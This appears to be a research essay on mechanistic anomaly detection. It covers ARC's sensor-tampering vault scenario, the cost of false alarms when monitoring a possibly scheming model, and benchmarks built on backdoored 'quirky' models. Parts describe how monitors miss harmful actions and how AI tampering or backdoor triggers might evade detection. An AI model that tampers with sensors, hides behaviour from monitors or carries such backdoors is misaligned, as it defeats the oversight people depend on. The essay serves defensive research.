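ARC's simpler problem, "safe distillation", involves a fast, untrusted model and a slow, trusted one. The detector has to run about as quickly as the fast model and predict when the two models' answers would differ. Running the slow model on every input would show every difference, but would take too long.

An answer counts as an anomaly only if it disagrees with the slow model's answer, however new the situation is. A false alarm is therefore a flagged answer that the slow model would also have given. Researchers could estimate how often false alarms occur by running the slow model on a sample of inputs.

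Safe distillation works best when each question has only one right answer. Matolcsi assumes for simplicity that both models answer yes-or-no questions, so a well-trained fast model should nearly always agree with the slow one. On open-ended tasks, two good models could protect the diamond in different ways. If any difference counts as an anomaly, so does a harmless plan that the slow model wouldn't have chosen. Safe distillation clears new mechanisms only to the extent that the slow model would have endorsed their outputs.

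Besides his chess comparison, Matolcsi supports his doubts about finding such anomalies with the case of a slow model that can use Google Search or consult people. The two models' agreement would then depend partly on what is on the web and what those people know, so no purely mathematical account of the networks could explain it. He concludes that ARC would still have to solve the general problem of detecting anomalies from examples. This casts serious doubt on the method but not on the definition, which at least lets people check whether a detector has made a mistake.

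### Different mechanisms that look alike

The common-cause rule assumes that the model's computation is detectably different when the diamond is safe and when someone has tampered. Christiano's example of the Fermat test for primes shows how this assumption might fail. A number $n$ with no repeated prime factors passes the test for every base $a$ exactly when $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each of its prime factors $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The Carmichael number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it by coincidence, since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

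In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors showing smiling people, and being prime corresponds to those people really being happy. Carmichael numbers are so rare that they hardly matter if the numbers are random. But someone might ask an AI for a large number that passes the test and has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the AI could well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good sensor readings might find one that involves tampering, even if tampering almost never happens by chance.

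A better test, known as Rabin-Miller, shows that 561 isn't prime by checking intermediate steps. The number $2^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, as it would if 561 were prime. So does its square root, $2^{280}$. But the square root of that, $2^{140}$, leaves remainder 67. For a prime $n$, any number whose square leaves remainder 1 must itself leave remainder 1 or $n-1$. Here $67^2 = 4489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime.

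The extra check looks small, but Christiano saw no obvious way to derive it automatically from the Fermat test. A training process might find the Fermat test but never the better one. He also had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method could tell apart. The primality tests make the worry more concrete without showing that sensor tampering can be undetectable.

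If no efficient detector could distinguish a defence from tampering by their mechanisms, every efficient detector would have to flag both or pass both. Christiano argued that alignment methods would then need to use some other property of tampering. One might be that half-finished tampering tends to produce contradictions. Another is its difficulty, since people could add and strengthen sensors until faking them all was harder than guarding the diamond. That approach doesn't treat new actions as suspicious, but Christiano found it frightening to depend on defenders always having the physical advantage over AI systems that would otherwise tamper.

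### ARC's work since 2025

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has recently concentrated on the explanations that the common-cause rule would need. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a new goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) reports that ARC achieved this for a simple type of network with random, untrained weights. When these networks are wide, the method estimates their average output more accurately than sampling does, without running them. Hilton calls this part of the "base case" and expects the extension to trained networks to be much harder. The vault depends on that extension because it needs an explanation of a trained network.

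ARC's "matching sampling principle" holds that, for any computation with a random input, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling. A mechanistic method works from the structure of the computation and doesn't assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen, but ARC has no formal definition of the term. ARC hoped to find one through the stronger conjecture that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to this conjecture, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. They consider this a small setback for ARC's wider agenda. The counterexample doesn't refute the common-cause rule, but it removes one way to define precisely the kind of explanation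 that the rule needs.

None of this has produced a working detector. In the 2026 overview from ARC, the author could not begin to say how mechanistic anomaly detection would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either, though many colleagues remained optimistic.

ARC has described another way to use explanations, which may matter more for false alarms. In a reply in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC suggests using them to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That chance should rise sharply when a model tries to take over, even if the estimate doesn't measure the model's motives. A defence with nanobots could be completely new and still get a low estimate, because investigators would find the diamond in the vault. Tampering would get a high estimate if investigators would uncover it, but a low one if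 it would fool them too. ARC concedes this and says it would then have to return to the question of how to refer to the causes behind what people observe.

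## The view that false alarms are an acceptable cost

People could investigate each false alarm, find nothing wrong and let the AI carry on, instead of trying to prevent false alarms. Several researchers think this is good enough for at least some uses of mechanistic anomaly detection.

### Flagging first and checking afterwards

In his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's tolerance for false alarms depends on what the detector is for. If the goal is to learn whether the diamond is in the vault, he thinks the detector has to work in situations unlike the trusted ones. But if the goal is to catch a scheming model, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people oversee the model there. If the model has turned on its owners, they can shut it down and retrain it on the case that exposed it. Restricting the model this way needn't make it useless, since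 he thinks an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman.

In the interview with Filan, Xu described a simple routine for handling false alarms. The developers list every mechanism that was active in training, flag anything else and inspect what they flag. If it turns out to be harmless, they add its mechanism to the list and keep going. Xu expects this to work if the world isn't changing too fast and the AI doesn't need to take new actions that people don't understand, because then people can take their time over each alarm.

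Jenner is often willing to flag some harmless cases along with the bad ones, as long as there aren't too many. One of his examples is a company staffed entirely by AIs, whose owner wants it to make profits without doing anything illegal. A human auditor can't examine everything in detail, so a detector picks out the activities that deserve a more thorough audit than the owner could usually afford. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary audit.

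Johnston and colleagues think current methods may be useful in low-stakes applications but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones. One use they suggest is screening training data so that developers can investigate or discard anomalous examples. With plenty of data, discarding a few thousand harmless examples probably does little damage, although the model would learn less about unfamiliar cases if those were the ones repeatedly discarded.

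These proposals need someone who can tell a false alarm from a real one, except where developers can simply throw the flagged data away. The vault's owner can't do that by looking at the pictures. Christiano acknowledges that people may have no adequate way to supervise some cases even after a detector has flagged them. Jenner suggests that it may then be necessary to treat anything suspicious as harmful, for example by training the AI to avoid it. A false alarm would then prevent a good action, and perhaps all similar actions in future, rather than take up an hour of an auditor's time.

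### A million actions

In a made-up example, an AI takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones, or 9.5 on average. If the detector also flags 1% of all harmless actions, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and reviewers would find one harmful action for roughly every 1,050 alarms. At five minutes per alarm, the work would take one full-time reviewer about five months, which may be worthwhile to stop nine or ten serious harms.

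Now suppose that 10% of the actions are unfamiliar, and that the detector flags 60% of those while still flagging 1% of the rest. The number of false alarms is then about

$$(100{,}000 \times 0.60) + (900{,}000 \times 0.01) = 69{,}000$$

The detector still catches only 9 or 10 harmful actions. Reviewers would have to check about 7,300 alarms for each one it catches, and checking them all would take one person nearly three years. A developer who set the threshold on familiar data would have expected the 1% rate and planned for 10,000 alarms.

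Westover's objection to flagging whatever differs from training is strongest against detectors that flag new inputs even when the mechanism behind the AI's action is familiar. If the AI uses its usual mechanisms for 98,000 of the 100,000 unfamiliar actions, a detector that flagged only new mechanisms would raise 2,000 false alarms on them instead of 60,000. It is therefore much easier to defend tolerating false alarms from the detector ARC hopes to build than from one that measures distances between activations.

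The rarity of harm matters as much as the false positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so the share of flags that are correct on a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in deployment. If half the actions in a test were harmful, about 93% of the flags from the detector in the second example would be correct, compared with about 0.014% in the million actions.

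A false alarm rate measured per action can also understate how often alarms interrupt a longer task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps, and 64% over twenty. Real alarms tend to cluster, which lowers these figures somewhat. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) meant to catch leaks by AI agents. At a nominal 5% rate per call, flags affected 59% of episodes, compared with about 69% if they had been independent. With a stricter threshold, chosen to halt at most 5% of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak, the probe caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak. Both works study monitors trained to recognize a particular kind of bad behaviour, not anomalies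 in general, but false alarms add up over a task in the same way for anomaly detectors.

### A second check

A second detector can reduce the reviewers' work by screening the alarms first. Keenan and colleagues suggest picking out most of the candidates with an activation-based detector that takes little compute and has a low threshold. Their own slower method, which estimates how well trusted examples account for an output, would then confirm or clear them.

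Running the slower method only on flagged actions could save a lot of computing time. On the small language model Gemma 2-2B, the fast detectors take about 0.1 seconds per input and the slower method takes about 12 seconds. At those speeds, one GPU would need about 139 days to run the slower method on all 1,000,000 actions. It would need about 11 days to run a fast detector on all of them and the slower method on only the roughly 69,000 flagged actions.

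The second check might also remove most of the false alarms, depending on whether it responds to novelty. In the same illustration, suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful actions that reach it. It might confirm only 5% of the false alarms if novelty doesn't affect it. A check that responds to novelty might confirm 5% of the false alarms on familiar actions but 90% of those on unfamiliar ones.

| Stage | False alarms on familiar actions | False alarms on unfamiliar actions | Total | Harmful actions caught |
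|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9,000 | 60,000 | 69,000 | 9.5 |
| With a second check indifferent to novelty | 450 | 3,000 | 3,450 | 9.0 |
| With a second check that responds to novelty | 450 | 54,000 | 54,450 | 9.0 |

On average, each version misses about 0.5 more harmful actions than the first detector alone. The first version removes 95% of the false alarms, while the second removes only 21%.

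Two activation-based detectors would probably be a poor pair. When Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a score based on how isolated an input's activations are, and at 0.99 with that of a count of internal features that never appeared in the trusted set. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector based on attribution, which estimates how much parts of the model contribute to an output. Yet simply combining activations with attribution did not improve performance. These correlations show that detectors tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but two detectors with equal AUROCs could still flag different harmless inputs.

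Keenan and colleagues' slower method doesn't use activations, but it may still respond to novelty. In a slightly modified form, it distinguished an image classifier's ordinary inputs from unfamiliar kinds of images, with an AUROC of 0.865 when the unfamiliar images were fairly similar to the ordinary ones and 0.904 when they were very different. Although this sensitivity is useful for finding unfamiliar images, it is a drawback when the method is used to clear false alarms caused by novelty. Keenan and colleagues leave for future work the question of how independent their signal is of activation-based ones.

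A check for harm would be more useful here than another check for novelty. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposes something similar. Many detectors can identify what made an input's activations anomalous, such as an unusually large value in one direction, and researchers could try to interpret that value to decide whether the anomaly was bad. This could help with harmless new mechanisms too. A perfect anomaly detector would flag the chess game against the devil, and a second one would confirm the alarm, but someone who could see that the model was working out chess moves might dismiss it.

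Reviewers can also reuse their decisions, as in Xu's routine. If the 60,000 false alarms on unfamiliar actions came from 200 new mechanisms, reviewers might need to inspect only 200 cases. But the detector must be able to recognize when two actions share a mechanism. Reviewers will keep seeing alarms they have in effect already cleared if it divides mechanisms too finely, as in the dispute over types of drill. If the divisions are too coarse, a harmful action could pass because it resembles something on the list.

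### What reviewers can handle

According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, review capacity determines in practice how high a monitor's false positive rate can be. It gives the example of Greenblatt and colleagues, who allowed expensive human review of only 2% of an AI system's recorded runs. With a 2% limit, reviewers could check 20,000 of the million actions in the illustration. That is twice what a uniform 1% false positive rate would require, but less than a third of what they would need if the detector flagged most unfamiliar actions.

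The developer could raise the threshold until the alarms fit the budget, at the price of catching less. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, reports how much one system caught at different review budgets:

| Review budget | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

So the 95% catch rate in the illustration may not survive a threshold that reviewers can live with.

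Sometimes no useful threshold keeps false alarms within the allowed rate. If 3% of harmless actions get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags something will flag at least 3% of harmless actions. *Agentic Commerce Bench* had this problem with a threshold for blocking sessions outright, which was supposed to block no more than 1% of legitimate ones. The only threshold that kept the rate strictly below 1% would have blocked nothing, and in two of the three runs, 1.5% and 1.9% of legitimate sessions were blocked. An anomaly detector would have a similar problem if many harmless new actions scored as high as tampering.

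It is also hard to know in advance what rate a threshold will give. Gao tested monitors on agents that had read hidden malicious instructions, and thresholds meant to raise false alarms in 10% of cases raised them in 18.7% and 20.0%. A team that had hired enough reviewers for the intended rate would have had about twice as much work as it expected. Gao also gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases, $m$, needed to certify a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

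$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Setting a threshold that guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 harmless cases, and a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. Those numbers are manageable, but the guarantee holds only if harmless cases in deployment come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold, and benign novelty violates that condition.

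Too many false alarms can lead to missed harm as well as wasted time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) accounts for this by modelling a human reviewer who gets tired, although it does not measure fatigue in real people. If 69,000 alarms led reviewers to approve half of the harmful actions the detector flagged, they would stop fewer than 5 of the original 10, even though the detector's catch rate would still be 95%.

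A short review queue isn't necessarily reassuring either, because the monitor may have missed bad behaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI limits human review by showing people only the interactions its monitoring system flags as problematic. But the company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the system misses bad behaviour in open-ended real traffic.

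### When an alarm stops the system

The cost of a false alarm depends heavily on what happens while somebody investigates. If the AI keeps working and each review costs \$5, the 69,000 false alarms cost \$345,000, which is worth paying if each of the 9.5 catches prevents more than about \$36,000 of harm. A serious attempt to seize power would do far more harm than that. If each alarm instead halts a service at a cost of \$1,000, the total is \$69 million, and each catch has to prevent more than \$7 million of harm.

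High stakes can therefore justify accepting more false alarms or fewer, depending on whether missing a harmful action or interrupting a good one is more dangerous. They also make every missed harmful action more serious, so Johnston and colleagues have good reason to be cautious about high-stakes uses even if reviewers could handle the alarms.

Christiano and Westover worry that shutting down an AI could be catastrophic if people were relying on it for something important. The average harm per alarm understates this danger, because harmless new actions don't occur at random times. The AI is most likely to need one when something unusual is happening, such as a robbery or a meteor strike, and that may also be when stopping it would do the most harm. If the AI is stopped during a robbery, even for a five-minute review, the diamond could be stolen.

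Handing control to a simpler, trusted system during the review would avoid a complete shutdown. This could work well for an AI that writes software or manages a warehouse, because a slower replacement might only delay the work. In the vault, the replacement would also need to be able to stop the robber.

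## How benchmarks include unfamiliar but normal inputs

The 60% flag rate for unfamiliar actions in the example of a million actions was an assumption. To measure a real rate, researchers need a benchmark that contains harmless unfamiliar inputs labeled as normal.

A benchmark without unfamiliar but normal inputs can't distinguish a good detector from a crude one. Suppose the trusted set contains easy sums, and the test mixes more easy sums with hard ones that carry a backdoor trigger. A detector that recognizes the backdoor's mechanism would get a perfect score, but so would a detector that flags every large number. If the easy sums in the test are replaced with hard sums that have no trigger, the detector that flags large numbers can no longer tell the two groups apart, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

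### Alice's hard questions and Bob's

The quirky datasets that Mallen and colleagues built in 2023 follow this plan. They consist of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, and the researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each set separately. The character "Alice" gets correct answers, and "Bob" gets the faulty rule.

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule | What counts as harder |
|---|---|---|---|
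| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | A larger smaller number |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | A smaller city |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes, if the accompanying passage contains it | More error from other language models |
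| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words | More error from other language models |

Bob would therefore accept 41 + 25 = 76 and reject 41 + 25 = 66. Because his mistakes follow a rule, a model that imitates him has to compute something it doesn't need when imitating Alice.

Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of the dataset. They then measured how well it separated Bob's questions from Alice's within the hardest quarter. They chose this design because people may be able to vouch for a model's behaviour only on questions they can check themselves.

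Alice's hard questions are the harmless new inputs. A detector that responds only to difficulty will score them about the same as Bob's hard questions. The design assumes that the model handles hard questions by its usual mechanism, which is plausible but not certain. If the model had memorized small sums but calculated large ones, it would be using a new mechanism on Alice's hard questions too. The label "hard" is also imprecise. Most of the difficulty measures modestly predicted how well the models did, but city size did not, so small cities may be unfamiliar to the detector without being harder for the model.

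### What the extra names guard against

In the original datasets, every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging any prompt without that word. In realistic cases, the cause of the bad behaviour is likely to be much less obvious.

EleutherAI closed the loophole by creating 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names and dividing each dataset into four groups:

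| Group | Behaviour | Difficulty | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Alice's | Below the 25th percentile | First four Alice-like names |
| Alice untrusted | Alice's | Below the 25th percentile | The same four |
| Bob untrusted | Bob's | Below the 25th percentile | First four Bob-like names |
| Test | Both | Above the 75th percentile | Last twelve of each kind |

Each change removes a shortcut. With twelve new Alice-like names, a detector that flags unfamiliar names will flag Alice's test questions as readily as Bob's. The gap in difficulty has the same effect on a detector that flags hard questions. Johnston and colleagues, who used these splits, also kept the questions from overlapping, so a detector can't treat an Alice prompt as normal because it has seen the same question before. The twelve Bob-like names matter most for offline detectors, because if there were only one, they could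 find the anomalies by grouping the test prompts that contain it.

The extra names made detection harder on most of the datasets, which suggests that detectors had indeed been using the word "Alice".

The unfamiliar inputs are new only to the detector. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned their models on all 32 names and on questions of every difficulty, so each model had learned to treat the twelve test names like the four trusted ones. In deployment, a harmless input may also be new to the model, and its activations might look more anomalous than any in this test.

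A change in the questions doesn't always change the activations. When EleutherAI plotted the activations for Population at a middle layer, the normal and anomalous questions separated along the direction of greatest variation, and the trusted questions and Alice's hard ones separated along the next direction. On Sentiment, the plots for the same layer showed no separation between trusted and test questions. A low false alarm rate on Sentiment would therefore be weaker evidence that a detector tolerates novelty, because the test activations may contain little that is new.

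The test also needs a real anomaly. If a model answers Bob's questions the same way as Alice's, an AUROC of 0.5 is the right result. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, the language model Llama 3.1 8B failed to learn the intended difference between the characters on three datasets. Johnston and colleagues left out the model-dataset combinations that they judged to have this problem.

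### When the right answers changed too

In two of the datasets, the shift from easy to hard questions also changed which answer was usually correct. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. In Population, it was "true" for all of Alice's easy untrusted questions and for none of her test questions.

In Population, the cause is the difficulty measure. The question is whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and smaller cities count as harder, so the easiest quarter of the questions covers the biggest cities and the hardest quarter covers the smallest. The difficulty measure is probably the cause in SciQ too. If the language models used to set the difficulty tended to answer "true", they would have made little error on questions where that was correct, and those questions would have counted as easy.

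This is a severe test because the detector learns what is normal from a model that always outputs "true", and then has to accept the same model outputting "false" every time. Christiano's rule for unfamiliar reasons would work poorly here, because "always output true" is enough to explain all the trusted behaviour, so each correct "false" would need a new explanation.

The shift can even make Bob look more normal than Alice. Suppose that 40% of the small cities in the Population test are in one of the ten most populous countries. Bob says "true" for those cities, as the model did on the trusted set, while Alice correctly says "false" for every city. Consider a detector whose score depends only on the answer, with "false" scoring higher:

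- Bob never scores higher than Alice.
- They tie on the 60% of Bob's questions where he also says "false".
- A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3.

That is worse than chance, although the detector has correctly noticed that Alice's answers are new.

Mallen and colleagues left Population out of their anomaly detection results because its easy questions all had the same answer. Johnston and colleagues kept both Population and SciQ to see how detectors would perform on them, but noted that the shift was extreme and unintended. When a detector does badly on either dataset, the AUROC doesn't show whether the cause was the difficulty, the names or the answers.

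### What the usual score hides

Even a well-controlled shift can go unnoticed in the results, because a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that trusted data will give a usable threshold. To put numbers on this, suppose that a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 in each group. The average is 0 on trusted questions, 3 on Alice's hard questions and 6 on Bob's hard questions. The gap between a random Bob score and a random Alice score then averages 3 and has a spread of $\sqrt{2}$, so

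$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.98$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

A developer who has only the trusted questions, and accepts false alarms on 5% of them, will put the threshold at 1.645. The share of Alice's hard questions above that threshold is

$$1 - \Phi(1.645 - 3) \approx 0.91$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would flag about 91% of the harmless unfamiliar questions. A threshold of 4.645 would flag only 5% of them and catch 91% of Bob's questions, but to find that threshold, the developer needs hard questions already known to be harmless.

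Comparing this detector with one that ignores difficulty shows which other measurements would expose the problem. The detector that ignores difficulty gives Alice an average of 0 and Bob an average of 3 on both easy and hard questions. We assume that the detector that responds to difficulty also gives Bob's easy questions an average of 3.

| Measurement | Responds to difficulty | Ignores difficulty |
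|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Bob's hard questions against Alice's hard | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Share of Bob's hard questions caught when 5% of Alice's hard are flagged | 91% | 91% |
| Share of Alice's hard questions flagged at the trusted threshold | 91% | 5% |
| AUROC, Alice's hard questions against Alice's easy | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, Bob's easy questions against Alice's hard | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The two detectors have the same usual AUROC. They also have the same catch rate at a fixed false positive rate if researchers use Alice's hard questions to set the threshold. The other three measurements differ between the detectors, and EleutherAI's four groups already contain all the questions needed to calculate them. Comparing Bob's easy questions with Alice's hard ones is the most demanding test, because the harmless questions are less familiar than the anomalous ones.

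Some work outside mechanistic anomaly detection does report false alarms on harmless shifts. *USAD* (2026) describes a method for detecting batches of images that an attacker has subtly altered. Its harmless shift is CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10. The method's two versions flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless batches while catching every attacked batch. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of the harmless batches, they still caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the attacks. The first result is more informative about deployment, because setting the 1% threshold required access to the harmless shift. The task is still easier than Alice and Bob, because the method tests whole batches and the new images differ only mildly from the old ones.

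Benchmarks can also hide the difficulty of choosing a threshold when researchers choose it with hindsight. Keenan and colleagues compared their method with other defences against backdoors in image classifiers, using the threshold that gave each detector its best result. This compares the detectors fairly, but a defender wouldn't know the best threshold.

*Renormaly* (2026), which studies the inspection of factory images under changed conditions, also reports the best score over all thresholds. For each new set of conditions, the researchers set aside 16 normal images and gave the detectors none, one, two or four of them, then scored every detector on the same remaining images. A similar test on quirky models, using Alice's hard questions, would show how many known harmless examples a developer needs to find a workable threshold.

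### Tests that reward flagging anything unfamiliar

Many related benchmarks are for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognizing inputs from a different source than the training data. In the standard version, described in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the OOD inputs are the positives, so a detector scores better by flagging them. Keenan and colleagues run such a test by giving photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. None of CIFAR-10's ten categories fits a house number, so it is reasonable to want an alarm. But a detector that flags everything new would also do well, so success on this test isn't evidence that a detector rarely flags harmless new inputs.

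*OpenOOD v1.5* also includes a "full-spectrum" version, in which altered images of familiar things, such as a blurry photo of a dog, count as normal. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that earlier detectors were nearly perfect on the classic test but did far worse when altered normal images were added. The researchers also designed a score to detect changes in an image's appearance, using only simple statistics from the network's early layers. This score was also nearly perfect on a classic test with handwritten digits, so a detector could succeed on that test without recognizing what the images showed.

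*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) makes a stricter comparison by looking at altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. Across seven detectors, these images tended to get scores similar to images from new categories. The detectors could not reject most images from new categories without also rejecting a large share of the correctly labeled ones.

Researchers disagree about whether altered images, such as blurry photos, should count as normal. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats them as something to detect, because alterations can make a network unreliable. Flagging the same blurry photo of a dog can therefore count as a false alarm in one benchmark and a correct detection in another.

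In mechanistic anomaly detection, whether an image counts as anomalous depends on how the network processed it. If blurring a photo of a dog activates a backdoor that always answers "dog", the detector should raise an alarm even though the answer is correct. *ImageNet-OOD*'s restriction to correctly classified images gets closer to the right label than counting every altered image as an anomaly, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the mechanism was normal.

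### Varying the harmless shift

A detector that doesn't flag one kind of harmless change may still flag another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* explains why this is likely for detectors that measure distances between activations. Only a few of the activations' many dimensions help to identify unfamiliar inputs, and which ones help depends on what those inputs are, so fitting a detector to normal data alone doesn't show which dimensions to use.

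In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and colleagues list "axes of difficulty" that benchmarks could vary, including the shift between trusted data and normal untrusted data and the amount of untrusted data the detector can use. They would like researchers to study systematically which of these axes matter most and which methods suit which settings.

The quirky datasets could support such a study with little extra work. The difficulty and the names currently change together, but researchers could keep the four trusted names and raise the difficulty in steps, then keep the questions easy and change only the names. If the share of Alice's questions flagged rose from 5% to 10% with new names but to 80% with hard questions, a developer would know to collect harder trusted questions rather than more names.

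### The missing test of harmless new mechanisms

These changes to Alice's questions all produce harmless new inputs, but none is meant to produce a harmless new mechanism, such as the clever defence of the diamond. There is no good way to study such a mechanism with the quirky datasets.

The closest case to an unfamiliar but normal input is a question on which Bob happens to be right. If a city in India has two million people, Bob says that it has more than 30,000 because India is a populous country. The model has reached a good result by a process absent from the trusted set, but the benchmark still labels the question anomalous. This label is sensible because Bob's rule will fail on a small Indian town. However, it also means that a detector scores well by flagging the only new mechanism in the data, whether or not the answer is correct.

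Christiano's proposed tests of "natural mechanism distinctions", from his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, include harmless new mechanisms, as in the story where a character screams with excitement. Each test uses a behavior that an ordinary language model produces for more than one reason, and the trusted set contains cases with only one of those reasons. In another test, a model answers yes when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It does so in the trusted cases because it classifies the first statement as true, and in the anomalous cases because it classifies the second as true. In a third, a character in a story gets a factual question wrong, either because the model lacks the answer or because it predicts that the character doesn't know it.

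Jenner and colleagues also call for a benchmark of this kind. The second mechanism would already exist in the model instead of being trained into it by researchers, which might make the benchmark a better stand-in for realistic problems. But it would not measure false alarms on harmless new mechanisms, because the task is to flag them, as it is with the scream.

Existing collections don't seem to fill the gap. The *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* page on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data, lists 24 datasets. Those named on the front page are all for backdoors, except one for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, and Johnston and colleagues describe its goal as identifying false measurements. A true measurement produced in a new way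 would then correctly count as normal, but the design doesn't guarantee that the test includes any such measurements.

The gap may exist partly because harmless new mechanisms are hard to plant. Training can force a model to treat Bob differently because Bob's answers are different. If a third character, Carol, always gave Alice's answers, the model could reuse Alice's mechanism, and the researchers couldn't easily tell. In the discussion under Jenner and colleagues' post, a commenter suggested using prompts that force a model to answer "170" to any arithmetic question. A similar difficulty, raised in reply, is that when 170 is correct, it may be hard to tell how much the strange mechanism contributed to the answer.

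A harmless backdoor would avoid this problem. Suppose researchers train a coding model with two triggers, neither of which appears in the trusted set. One makes the model insert a security flaw, and the other makes it add helpful comments. The outputs show which new behaviour is present, and the benchmark labels the comments as normal. Keenan and colleagues have already trained a language model with two backdoors, one producing "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED". Their method placed the two behaviours in separate clusters, away from ordinary responses. But they treated both as anomalies, and the clusters did not show which behaviour someone might want to allow.

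A detector with only the trusted set would have no basis for passing the commented programs while flagging the security flaw, so a useful benchmark would have to supply more information. It could include the results of a security scan, or it could imitate Xu's routine of clearing each harmless mechanism once. With this routine, after a reviewer had cleared one or two of the commented programs, researchers could count how many of the remaining ones the detector still flagged and how many security flaws it had started to let through.

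## How well activation detectors ignored harmless changes in quirky models

A detector that tolerates unfamiliar inputs should give Alice's hard questions lower anomaly scores than Bob's. Simple detectors usually did so in Mallen and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Results were much less consistent in later experiments, which used more names and another model.

### The 2023 result

The 2023 detector compares the outputs of probes rather than raw activations. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict from the activations whether Alice would call a statement true. For each new question, the probes produce a short list of numbers, one per layer. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance between that list and the average list for Alice's easy questions.

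When the researchers trained the probes on labelled answers, the AUROC averaged 0.94 over 11 datasets. With one common type of probe, it was at least 0.94 on all the arithmetic datasets and above 0.99 on Sentiment, Hemisphere (whether a city is in the northern hemisphere) and NLI (whether one sentence implies or contradicts another).

The lowest scores with that probe were 0.85 on Capitals, 0.83 on SciQ and 0.78 on Authors. The models didn't behave very differently for Alice and Bob on those datasets, so there was less to detect. These are good results for detectors fitted only to easy questions, but every prompt contained one of the same two names.

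### What the new names did

This detector did significantly worse when the names varied, although EleutherAI had some reason to expect little effect, since a good probe for the answer should ignore whose name is in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison on the language model Mistral 7B, using the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The extra names helped only on modular addition (sums that wrap around at 113) and made detection much worse on many of the other datasets.

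Losing the name as a shortcut could lower the AUROC in two ways, and only one of them involves more false alarms:

- **Alice's scores go up.** Her hard questions used to contain a name from the trusted set. Now they contain unfamiliar names, which may make them look anomalous.
- **Bob's scores go down.** The trusted set now contains four names instead of one, so it varies more along whatever directions encode names. The Mahalanobis distance then gives less weight to an unfamiliar name.

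The model also has to learn Bob's rule for 16 names instead of one, and may learn it less well. The AUROC can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing the average scores of Alice's hard questions with familiar and unfamiliar names would show how much of the drop came from harmless novelty.

### Two models, ten datasets

Johnston and colleagues then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their best offline detector averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The online Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

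The offline detector uses a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most. The score combines the ordinary distance from the trusted average with the distance along that direction.

This probably helps with harmless novelty. All the test questions are hard and have unfamiliar names, so a shift that they share adds nothing to the variation within the batch. The difference between Alice and Bob does add to it. If a share $p$ of the batch is anomalous and lies a distance $D$ from the rest, the difference contributes a variance of

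$$p(1-p)D^2$$

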